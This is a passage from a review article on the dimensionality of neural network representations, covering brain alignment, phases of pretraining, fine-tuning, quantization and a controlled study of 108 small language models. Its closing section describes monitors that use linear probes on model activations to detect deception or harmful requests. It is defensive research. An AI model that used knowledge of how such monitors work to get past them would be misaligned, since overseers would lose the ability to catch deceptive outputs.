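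Elmoznino and Bonner measured 568 convolutional layers from 46 networks, mostly ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s. Some networks were trained to classify objects, others were trained without labels or on indoor scenes, and some were untrained. For each layer, they averaged each feature over all positions in the image and computed the participation ratio on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They then used each layer to predict recordings from two macaques, taken at 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area that supports object recognition.

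Layers with a higher participation ratio predicted responses to held-out images better. This generally held when networks were compared at the same layer, so depth alone does not explain it. The relationship also held separately for untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks, and a similar pattern appeared in fMRI scans of four people. It did not appear in the primary visual cortex of monkeys shown simple textures. Many of the layers that predicted best had an eigenspectrum close to the 1/n form that Stringer and colleagues reported in mice.

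Elmoznino and Bonner also tested the networks on 50 object categories absent from their training data. They averaged the representations of 50 images per category and assigned each further image to the category with the nearest average. Layers with a higher participation ratio classified images more accurately, which agrees with the results on new-class shift.

Their explanation is geometric. If the points of a class fill a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, their positions along any line through the centre have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+2}$. That is 0.29 in 10 dimensions and 0.10 in 100, so in high dimensions few points lie far from their own centre in the direction of another class. In the real networks, images did lie closer to their class centre along the lines towards other class centres when the participation ratio was higher, but only in comparisons within one architecture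 and layer.

Conwell and colleagues compared trained networks with very different architectures and found no correlation between effective dimensionality and how well the networks matched visual cortex. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that normalization layers and other design choices change the eigenspectrum for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned, and they advise against comparing the participation ratio across architectures. That advice would also count against Yadav's comparison of 13 families. In addition, Conwell and colleagues did not average over positions, so their measure of dimensionality mixes the variety of features with how activity varies across the image.

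A better match does not show that the brain's own code is high-dimensional. The score depends on a linear regression, which has more directions to combine when the network is higher-dimensional. In simulations by Elmoznino and Bonner, this alone could make high-dimensional models predict brain responses better. But they found the same relationship with representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between images without fitting any weights, so flexible fitting cannot be the whole explanation.

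Flexible fitting can also pick out the wrong model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements of which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then used each fitted model to generate artificial answers and checked whether that model predicted those answers better than the other models did. Even with millions of answers, it did so less than 80 per cent of the time. They traced some of the mistakes to the effective dimensionality of the fitted representations. The same problem could affect the brain scores of Yu and colleagues, since these also come from fitted regressions.

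The two brain studies do not directly contradict each other. Yu and colleagues estimated global dimension from large neighbourhoods and compared the embeddings of pretrained models. Elmoznino and Bonner used the participation ratio and included layers at every depth. A network with compact, widely separated clusters could do well by both measures.

Comparing layers instead of models may reverse the sign of the correlation, even with the same type of estimator. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that, in most of the language models it examines, intrinsic dimension estimated from nearest neighbours has a strong positive correlation with how well the representations predict brain activity.

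## How dimensionality rises and falls as a language model is trained

The dimensionality of a language model's representations changes direction several times during training. Li and colleagues tracked it from the first steps of training to the finished chatbot, and linked the changes to the models' abilities and to how well they performed on unfamiliar data. The evidence for the link to abilities is stronger.

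### Three phases of pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Most developers release only the finished model, but a few also publish checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Li and colleagues used checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo-2 models, which have 1 and 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and of EleutherAI's Pythia models, which range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint and collected the last layer's representation of each text's last token. They then computed the effective rank and the spectral exponent α from the eigenvalues of the representations' covariance matrix.

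The training loss fell almost steadily, while the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. In the first phase, the effective rank dropped quickly while the learning rate (the size of each training step) was still increasing. Text from an OLMo-2 checkpoint at step 1,000 was mostly repetition. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold in the "entropy-seeking" phase. In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrated in the strongest directions, so the effective rank fell and α rose. The same pattern appeared in the intermediate layers, with other text collections, and with different numbers and lengths of texts. Late in its training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 seemed to begin another round of expansion and compression, so three phases may not be the full sequence.

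To find out what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model, which uses no neural network. It finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text and counts which tokens came next there. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, that run was at most five tokens long in 89 per cent of cases. If Pythia's probabilities rank answers in the same order as the ∞-gram model's, Pythia has probably learned which short sequences are common. The rank correlation between the two rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

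Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low until about that peak and then rose steeply, so most of the improvement came during compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models memorize short sequences while their representations expand, and learn to use longer context while their representations compress. The conclusion about longer context is less certain, because most trivia questions are only a sentence long and a model with no reference text has to rely on facts stored during training. The scores may mainly reflect how many of those facts it has stored.

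On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy improved in both phases. Across the checkpoints of each model, it correlated negatively with effective rank and positively with α:

| Model | Correlation of SciQ accuracy with effective rank | Correlation with α |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | −0.759 | 0.810 |
| Pythia-1.4B | −0.713 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.635 | 0.694 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.885 | 0.837 |
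| Pythia-12B | −0.839 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.616 | 0.540 |

Checkpoints with lower-dimensional representations were usually better at answering science questions. But accuracy rises during training, so any quantity that falls over most of training would show a similar correlation with accuracy. The p-values also depend on the checkpoints being independent, although each one continues from the one before. For the Pythia models, each p-value corresponds to about 20 checkpoints.

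The sign of the correlation must also depend on which checkpoints the researchers include. Accuracy rose during the expansion too, so accuracy and effective rank would be positively correlated within that phase alone. A model passes through the same effective rank at least twice, as the rank rises and as it falls, and has different abilities each time. A single measurement of effective rank is therefore weak evidence of how capable a model is if its stage of training is unknown.

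### A toy model of expansion and compression

Li and colleagues explain the phases with a model simple enough to analyse. One matrix turns each input into a representation with $d$ dimensions, and a second matrix, $W$, turns that into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Training reduces the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token.

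Let $F$ be the matrix of representations, with one row per example. Let $A$ hold the errors: for each example, the probability of every wrong token, and the probability of the right token minus 1. If η is the learning rate, gradient descent changes the two matrices at the rates

$$\dot{F} = -\eta A W^{\top}, \qquad \dot{W} = -\eta F^{\top} A.$$

Each matrix appears in the equation for the other, so the representations grow along directions that the output weights already use. With suitable starting values, the $k$-th singular value of $F$, which measures the spread along the $k$-th direction, changes as

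$$\dot{\sigma}_k = \eta\, g_k\, \sigma_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the strength with which the remaining errors push the representations along that direction. Li and colleagues stress that strong directions therefore grow faster than weak ones. But proportional growth cannot lower the effective rank on its own. If every singular value grows by 10 per cent, each direction keeps its share of the variance. The effective rank falls only if $g_k$ is larger for the strong directions, and this is where the frequencies of the tokens and the shortage of dimensions come in.

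Frequent tokens produce most of the early errors, so the model learns them first. It separates them from each other, then spreads their representations out, which makes its predictions more confident and raises the effective rank. It learns the rare tokens last. The model has fewer dimensions than tokens, so by then every direction is in use and the rare tokens have to share. Most of the new growth is in the strongest direction, which lowers the effective rank.

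Compression disappeared when Li and colleagues removed either condition. When all tokens were equally frequent, the effective rank rose and never fell. The same happened when token frequencies were unequal but the model had three dimensions for four tokens, which is almost enough. Training on squared error instead of cross-entropy also prevented compression.

Real language models meet both conditions. A few tokens make up much of any text, and Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 units per layer for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. However, the toy model is linear and its inputs are perpendicular to each other, so learning one example does not directly change the output for another. The toy model shows that these conditions can produce expansion followed by compression, but not that they do so in Pythia.

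### Do the phases recur?

Two studies from 2026 found similar patterns, one with a different measure and one in newly trained models. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) computed the participation ratio of the token representations within each of 96 long documents, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The ratio, averaged over the deeper layers, dropped sharply, recovered, and fell again late in training. The phases are therefore unlikely to result from using effective rank or from measuring only last tokens at the last layer. But Li and colleagues had also used Pythia models, so the study does not show that other training runs would follow the same pattern.

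In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text. One started from random weights, and the other three had first been trained on artificial data (logical derivations, nested brackets, or simple algorithms such as sorting). Effective rank rose and later fell in all four, although the turning point varied between layers. The paper does not describe an initial collapse.

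These models had the same amount of language training, which removes the main confounding factor in the SciQ correlations. During compression, the model that had first been trained on logic had the lowest effective rank. After training, it averaged 87.4 per cent accuracy on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3 per cent for the model that began from random weights, although the two predicted text almost equally well. It also lost less accuracy under pruning, which deletes the least important weights. With 40 per cent of the weights deleted, its accuracy fell by 14.4 per cent of its original value, compared with 24.7 per cent for the model without prior training.

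This agrees with the negative correlation between effective rank and accuracy. But Cheng and colleagues trained only one model per condition, and training on logic may improve the skills and lower the effective rank without either change causing the other. Tolerance of missing weights is also different from robustness to attacks or unfamiliar data.

Song and colleagues measured eight trained models from five families, with hidden widths from 1,536 to 5,120. In the deeper layers, the participation ratio within a document was close to 117 in all of them, with a typical deviation of at most about 20 per cent. Their 156 untrained networks varied far more. This measure can separate trained networks from untrained ones, but it varies little among good models, so it is of limited use for ranking them.

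### Removing the strongest directions

If compression improves a model by concentrating variance in its strongest directions, those directions should matter for its answers. Li and colleagues tested this on fully trained models by deleting either the strongest directions or all the others, then measuring accuracy on SciQ, where each question has four options and guessing would score about 0.25.

| Model | All directions | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 | Without the top 10 | Without the top 50 |
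|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.866 | 0.232 | 0.324 | 0.855 | 0.859 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.884 | 0.219 | 0.317 | 0.880 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.199 | 0.326 | 0.943 | 0.954 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

Pythia-1B did no better than guessing when it kept only its ten highest-variance directions, but it did slightly better without those ten than with all 2,048. The first result is less informative, because keeping ten directions discards more than 99 per cent of them, and any ten might do as badly. The second shows that the models could answer these questions without the directions that carry the most variance.

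Li and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer measures that use the whole eigenspectrum, such as effective rank, over counts of the top few directions. But effective rank weights each direction by its variance, which was a poor predictor of usefulness in this test. Suppose a layer has 2,048 directions whose eigenvalues fall as $1/n$. Deleting the top ten raises the participation ratio from about 41 to about 290, and the effective rank from about 280 to about 770. If a real model's spectrum is similar, this deletion, which barely affects its SciQ accuracy, would nearly triple its effective rank.

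Any single number computed from the eigenspectrum has this problem, because the eigenspectrum contains no information about which directions the later computation uses. The result also makes it less likely that the answers improve because variance becomes concentrated. Compression may instead be a side effect of learning rare tokens, as in the toy model.

### Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

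After pretraining, developers train a model further, in stages, to make it a useful assistant. Li and colleagues studied these stages in Tülu 3.1, which Ai2 built from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model's effective rank rose steadily throughout supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns to reproduce good responses to instructions.

It rose again during preference training. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses of which people preferred one. For each pair, it reduces

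$$-\ln \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}},$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ measure how much more likely the preferred and the rejected response have become since the start of the stage. Li and colleagues point out that this has the same form as the contrastive losses used to train image networks, which push unlike examples apart. Earlier work had found that such losses raise dimensionality.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where a program rewards correct solutions. This lowered the effective rank. It also seemed to narrow the range of solutions that the model would try. Li and colleagues tested this on problems from AMC 23, a mathematics competition, with a score called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model generates $N$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are right, the estimate is

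$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

If 2 of a model's 512 answers are correct, the estimated chance of at least one correct answer is 6 per cent in 16 attempts and 75 per cent in 256, so a model can score well at high $k$, the number of attempts, even if it rarely finds the solution. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than before with 16 attempts but lower with 256. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search. But they did not change the rank independently of the training, and a model that has learned to repeat its most successful approach might lose both variety and dimensions.

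Fine-tuning can also lower effective rank. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to forecast number series, such as measurements over time. Averaged over the model's 28 layers, effective rank fell from about 50 to 27 on number series and from about 165 to 25 on ordinary text, while the model lost much of its ability to predict text. Yet the effective rank of the middle layers rose. This result doesn't contradict the finding for Tülu, because Roger and colleagues changed the type of data and the training objective, but it means that the direction of change depends on the new task, the layer and the inputs used for measurement.

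### Does higher dimensionality make a fine-tuned model less robust?

Li and colleagues state in their abstract that supervised fine-tuning and DPO improve in-distribution performance but degrade out-of-distribution robustness. Their evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning alone, on a much smaller model than Tülu. They took checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a collection of about 161,000 conversations that people had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured in-distribution loss on held-out conversations from the same collection and out-of-distribution loss on AlpacaFarm, a smaller set of instructions and responses.

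After fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining had a lower in-distribution loss, but their out-of-distribution loss stopped improving or became slightly worse. Effective rank rose with more pretraining in this experiment, whereas in the SciQ comparison the better OLMo-2-1B checkpoints tended to have a lower effective rank. The two analyses presumably cover different stretches of training.

The researchers then made a second version of each checkpoint, fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm. Both versions answered prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of chat ability, and another language model, Cohere's Command A, judged which answer was better. With more pretraining, the Anthropic-HH version's win rate fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models pretrained for longer are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data.

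The Anthropic-HH version could have a lower win rate without having become worse, because the version trained on AlpacaFarm, which matches the test more closely, may have gained more from the extra pretraining. In a further comparison, Anthropic-HH versions from late in pretraining won nearly half of the time against the one from the final checkpoint. Their chat quality therefore hardly changed over that period, which supports this reading. None of these tests involved adversarial attacks, so they provide no evidence about adversarial robustness.

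The role of dimensionality is also unclear. The rise during fine-tuning was measured in Tülu, while the robustness results come from OLMo-2 checkpoints that differed in effective rank before fine-tuning. Those checkpoints also differed in the amount of text they were trained on and in their learning rate. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

The amount of pretraining is the better-supported explanation. Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, which they called catastrophic overtraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) gives a plausible account of the damage, tracing it to sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss as the weights change. In simple settings, gradient descent with learning rate η lets sharpness grow to about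 $2/\eta$, so halving the learning rate doubles the limit. Developers normally reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so the model may end up where sharpness is high, and an ordinary fine-tuning step then disturbs it more.

Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of their models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their sharpness stayed flat during that period, even as they were trained on more text, and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. From the same point, fine-tuning SmolLM3 on Anthropic-HH caused a greater loss of general abilities. This suggests that the harm comes from the falling learning rate and not from the extra text. However, they did not measure effective rank, and they say their evidence does not prove causation.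 They use "out-of-distribution" to refer to general abilities from pretraining, whereas Li and colleagues use it to refer to a different set of instructions.

Experiments that change training support the same conclusion. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models pretrained to be less sharp forget less in later training. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) changes only fine-tuning, and reports that moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, or mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, reduced the damage from overtraining. The same checkpoint, with the same effective rank, can therefore end up more or less robust depending on how it is fine-tuned.

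Comparing runs that differ only in their random seed can show whether representations matter when the amount of pretraining is equal. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of each other. Summaries of the representations' geometry barely correlated with test accuracy.

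The representations still strongly affected accuracy. Training two poor models to imitate a good model's internal representations raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27, whereas training them to imitate its outputs left it at about 0.07. In a separate experiment, Yang and Park fed each city's true coordinates into the model's layers, and accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, it stayed at 0.17. Shuffling changes only which city is at which point, so every measure of dimensionality gives the same value for the true and shuffled coordinates.

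## A controlled test in 108 language models

Checkpoints of one model differ in training time as well as geometry. A clearer test is to train many models from scratch under known settings and check whether geometry still predicts performance after accounting for those settings. Kulkarni and colleagues did this with 108 small language models. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, because earlier work had linked a low value to poor performance.

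### The unembedding matrix and late-training saturation

The unembedding matrix $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the model's final representation $h$ gives the tokens' scores:

$$z = W h.$$

A token gets a high score when $h$ points in a similar direction to that token's row of $W$. The smallest models in the study had a hidden width of 64 and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so all 50,304 scores depended on 64 numbers. The rank of $W$ therefore cannot exceed 64, so these models cannot produce every possible set of probabilities. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

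Kulkarni and colleagues computed the effective rank of $W$ from its singular values and divided it by the hidden width, so the maximum is 100 per cent.

The concern about low values came from the Pythia models, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot found in *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) that the loss of models with up to 410 million parameters rose late in training, a problem known as saturation. Pythia-160M's score on SciQ fell from 79.6 to 73.4 per cent between its best checkpoint and its last. The singular values of the small models' unembedding matrices had been growing more even, but at roughly the same time the largest one abruptly became dominant.

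They also froze several larger models and trained new unembedding matrices of limited rank for them. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. This suggested that models with layers narrower than this have too few directions to predict well.

Saturation recurs across training runs with different random seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes and found that accuracy dropped at every size below 410 million parameters. But all these runs shared an architecture, a codebase and a dataset. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) also used only Pythia. It found that layers whose weights had a lower effective rank tended to settle later in training, but described the relationship as purely correlational.

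### How the models differed

Kulkarni and colleagues used the architecture of Ai2's OLMo models and trained on the Pile, the same collection of text as Pythia. Their models came in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters without the embeddings, with hidden widths from 64 to 768. At each size, they changed the training settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size (sequences per training step) | 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 |
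| Weight decay | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.1, 1 or 10 times the recommended value |
| Final learning rate | 0, 1 or 10 per cent of the peak |
| Training tokens | 8, 32, 64 or 128 billion |

These add up to 18 variants per size, but one baseline configuration (8 billion tokens, a batch size of 32, a weight decay of 0.1 and the recommended learning rate, falling to 1 per cent) appears in all five rows. The 18 variants therefore cover 14 different configurations, or 84 across the six sizes. The researchers also raised the batch size from 32 to 512 as they raised the token budget from 8 to 128 billion, so the number of tokens never varied alone.

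### Loss, fine-tuning and forgetting

The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the models' rankings on two measures. The outcome is always a loss, so a negative correlation means models with a higher effective rank tended to do better. The controlled figures hold all the training settings constant, and an asterisk marks those significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Unembedding matrix | With controls | Final representations | With controls |
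|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution loss | −0.699 | −0.130 | 0.773 | −0.122 |
| Out-of-distribution loss | −0.672 | −0.127 | 0.831 | 0.117 |
| Loss after fine-tuning on mathematics | −0.642 | −0.177 | 0.905 | −0.308* |
| In-distribution loss after that fine-tuning | −0.626 | −0.180 | 0.877 | −0.049 |
| In-distribution loss after quantization | −0.687 | −0.210* | 0.726 | −0.069 |
| Out-of-distribution loss after quantization | −0.659 | −0.223* | 0.772 | 0.058 |

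On held-out text from the Pile, models with a higher effective rank in $W$ usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 per cent among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10 to 80 per cent among the smallest models with a loss of about 6.5. Most of the correlation disappeared with the settings held constant. Adding effective rank to a prediction based on model size, compute and tokens did not make it more accurate.

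The researchers measured out-of-distribution loss on a collection of programming languages. This loss was nearly linear in loss on the Pile, so in-distribution loss predicted it much better than effective rank did. In-distribution accuracy had been a far less reliable predictor of how well image classifiers transfer to new classes.

Kulkarni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Python code and, separately, on mathematical web pages. The best models tended to have a high effective rank, but others with an equal or higher rank did much worse. Pretraining loss did not reliably predict performance here either.

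They also tested for catastrophic forgetting, where fine-tuning makes a model worse at what it learned before. After fine-tuning, the models had similar losses on the Pile whatever their original effective rank. Models trained with the weakest weight decay had the most collapsed unembedding matrices, yet they tended to do best.

### Robustness to quantization

Of the outcomes tested, low effective rank looked most harmful for performance after quantization, which stores a trained model's weights at lower precision to save memory and computation. In the 4-million-parameter models, the loss after quantization rose almost steadily as effective rank fell. The 28-million-parameter models showed a similar pattern with a few outliers, while the results for the largest models were inconsistent. Some of the smallest models performed well before quantization despite an extremely low effective rank,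 but much worse afterward.

A toy case suggests why quantization might be different. Suppose a model has two units in its last layer, and the corresponding columns of $W$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The effective rank is 2. If we divide the second column by 100 and multiply the second unit's activation by 100, every token's score stays the same, but the effective rank of $W$ falls to about 1.06. So a low effective rank need not affect a model's predictions. But if quantization rounds the small numbers in the second column to zero, the model loses the second unit's entire contribution.

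The models that degraded most all had a weight decay of 0.01, which may also have allowed large weights to develop elsewhere in the network. With weight decay controlled for, the correlation with effective rank was still significant but weak, at about −0.2. The study did not include adversarial attacks, which differ from rounding errors.

### Pythia-14M and OLMo-14M

To test whether low effective rank causes saturation, Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The only architectural difference was that OLMo runs the two main parts of each layer, attention and the feed-forward network, in sequence rather than in parallel.

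Late in training, Pythia-14M's loss rose and its effective rank dropped sharply. Neither happened in OLMo-14M. A second OLMo-14M, trained on 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32, ended with a much lower effective rank than the first, but its loss did not rise.

Low effective rank is therefore not sufficient for saturation. The paper also says it is not necessary, but this comparison cannot show that, because the only model that saturated also lost rank. The second OLMo run was also short, with less than 3 per cent as many tokens as Pythia's, although it made about 122,000 updates to Pythia's 143,000. Its effective rank fell gradually, so an abrupt fall might still be a warning sign.

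Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that parallel attention contributes to the problem. They also found that the largest singular value of Pythia-14M's unembedding matrix was much higher than in their own models. They did not test either explanation by changing only the relevant feature in Pythia.

### How training settings can produce the correlation

Batch size had the clearest effect on effective rank, which was higher with larger batches, especially in the smaller models. The researchers suggest that in small batches, frequent tokens dominate the updates and push many rows of $W$ in similar directions. The loss, however, first fell and then rose as the batches grew. They suspect that retuning the learning rate for each batch size would reduce the rise.

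An invented example shows how this can mislead. Each row of the table contains three imaginary models with the same batch size.

| Batch size | Effective rank, per cent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30, 40, 50 | 5.3, 5.1, 5.3 |
| Medium | 60, 70, 80 | 4.9, 4.7, 4.9 |
| Very large | 85, 90, 95 | 5.5, 5.3, 5.5 |

Within each row, the Pearson correlation between effective rank and loss is exactly zero. Across the six models with small and medium batches, it is −0.79, which might lead someone who didn't know the batch sizes to conclude that a higher effective rank improves a model. Adding the three models with very large batches changes the correlation to 0.19, so its sign depends on which batch sizes the sample includes.

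Weight decay caused a similar problem in the real models. Stronger weight decay raised effective rank at every size, but the 4- and 8-million-parameter models performed best with weak decay. Larger models did better with somewhat more. Ending training at a higher learning rate preserved effective rank but made the loss worse. Models trained on more tokens had higher effective rank and lower loss, but they also used larger batches, which may account for the higher rank.

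Controlling for settings can also hide a real effect. If larger batches improved a model by raising its effective rank, holding batch size constant would remove much of the variation in rank needed to detect that effect. But these settings cannot affect loss mainly through effective rank, because several of them raised the rank and made the loss worse.

An experiment with weight tying, which uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, also supports this. In the smallest model, tying raised effective rank from 48.7 to 56.2 per cent but raised the loss from 6.68 to 6.78. In the largest, it raised effective rank from 84.6 to 87.6 per cent and lowered the loss from 4.62 to 4.59.

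The correlation may be stronger in larger models. With controls, it was 0.02 at 4 million parameters, around −0.24 at the three sizes from 16 to 40 million, and −0.48 at 75 million. Only the last figure is statistically significant, and there would be about a one in four chance of at least one significant result even if none of the six sizes had a real effect. Kulkarni and colleagues caution that they had only 18 observations per size. They also think their batches were more often too large for the small models, which would weaken the correlation at those sizes.

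### The final-layer representations

The results for representations are more relevant to the other studies of dimensionality, but they are secondary in this paper and mostly in its appendix. The researchers used the last token's representation at the last layer, as Li and colleagues did when they identified three phases of pretraining.

Without controls, models with higher-dimensional representations did worse, whereas the correlations for the unembedding matrix had the opposite sign. Model size probably explains most of this. After the researchers subtracted the linear effects of model size and token budget from the in-distribution loss, the correlation fell from 0.773 to −0.008. When they used a published scaling law to make the same adjustment, it fell only to 0.729, which suggests that the law fits these tiny models poorly and leaves much of the effect of size in place.

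Fine-tuning is a partial exception. With controls, higher effective rank in the representations was associated with lower loss on mathematics and also improved predictions of the loss on Python code. The paper's text says that the Python result does not generalize to mathematics, but its table shows a significant correlation of −0.308 for mathematics, which suggests that the result may generalize.

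Other measures of geometry were somewhat predictive, but not consistently. One was the average cosine similarity between representations, which is high when they point in similar directions. With controls, higher similarity was associated with higher loss on the Pile after fine-tuning on Python (0.274) but lower loss after fine-tuning on mathematics (−0.265). Using this measure to predict forgetting would therefore require knowing in advance which sign to expect. The study did not examine intermediate layers, where dimensionality might be more informative.

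### Evidence from changing the geometry directly

Defenders of geometric measures can best reply that this study is largely observational, while experiments that change geometry directly have found effects. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each on 11 billion tokens. All eight had the same main network, with a hidden width of 4,096, but the rank of the unembedding matrix was capped at values from 32 to 4,096. Loss and benchmark scores improved steadily as the cap rose. The model with the highest cap matched the final loss of the model with the lowest cap after only 700 million tokens.

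This is strong evidence, at a far larger scale than the 108 models, that the available rank matters. But a matrix can have full rank and a low effective rank, so the experiment does not show that raising effective rank helps when the cap stays the same. The cap also changes the scores the model can produce and the error signal that training sends back through the network.

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated these two effects in much smaller models. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving the rank of only the returning signal raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the matrix itself raised it by 0.180. The returning signal could therefore account for about a third of the second increase. Murugan also tested whether measurements of that signal predicted how well training would go, but none reliably improved a prediction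 that already included basic information such as the current loss and learning rate.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, changed the representations themselves by adding a training penalty that pushes the representations of different tokens in a text to point in different directions. When they continued training four existing models with the penalty, using three random seeds each, average scores on ten benchmarks were 0.7 to 1.5 points higher than after ordinary continued training. When they trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens, the penalty raised the average from 34.84 to 36.01.

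That second comparison used one run with the penalty and one without. Scores fell on four of the ten benchmarks, and TruthfulQA alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the total gain. The penalty also acts on angles, not on effective rank. A variant that discourages units from varying together comes closer to raising effective rank, but gave smaller average gains in all four existing models.

Even so, these results are evidence against Kulkarni and colleagues' advice to tune batch size and weight decay instead of optimizing geometry directly. A geometric penalty may improve a model even if effective rank is a poor way to compare existing models.

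### A matched comparison at larger scale

A larger study would have to compare models of the same size and architecture. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that the effective rank of representations changes with model size, and that state-space models, an alternative to transformers, have a higher rank than transformers of similar size. The study should also use models with hidden widths well above 1,000, because all 108 models here were narrower than the threshold Godey and colleagues proposed.

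Within that design, the researchers would train every model on the same data with the same batch size and weight decay, and use a penalty to raise effective rank in some runs and lower it in others. They would need to tune the learning rate separately for each condition, as Murugan did, to avoid mistaking the effect of a poorly chosen learning rate for an effect of rank. They would also need a control penalty that disturbs training about as much as the rank penalty does but doesn't change the rank. Three levels of effective rank and this control, with five seeds each, would take 20 runs, compared with Godey and Artzi's eight.

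To connect the result to robustness, researchers would measure the effective rank of both the unembedding matrix and the representations at several layers, then test the models on unfamiliar data and under attack. Effective rank would be a useful predictor only if adding it to in-distribution loss improved forecasts for models left out of the analysis. The Pythia models with ten seeds per size would make a first test easier, since their settings already match. However, their final accuracy varies little between seeds, with only two clear outliers among the 50 runs, so effective rank may have little variation to predict.

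## Dimensionality and the monitoring of language models from their internals

A monitor checks a language model for problems such as deception or harmful requests while people are using it. A monitor that uses only the text can miss a plausible lie, so researchers also train linear probes on the model's activations. Running these probes adds very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

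Dimensionality could matter to such monitors in three ways. Probes might work better on models with higher-dimensional representations. A probe might work better if it used only a few directions. And the dimensionality of the activations for one prompt or answer might be a warning sign. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a probe could do best with three directions whether the model's representations as a whole span ten dimensions or a thousand.

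Several of the studies below evaluate monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen positive example (such as a deceptive answer) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the monitor tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones.

### Hidden width and probe accuracy

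Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, compared probes across language models of different widths. Each probe used the last token's representation at the last layer to distinguish prompts about pleasant events, such as a message from a crush, from those about unpleasant ones, such as someone failing to turn up. The test prompts covered emotions absent from the probe's training. The probes were clearly more accurate in models with more than about 2,000 units per layer than in narrower ones. Teo and colleagues conclude that models need a large activation space to represent abstract concepts linearly.

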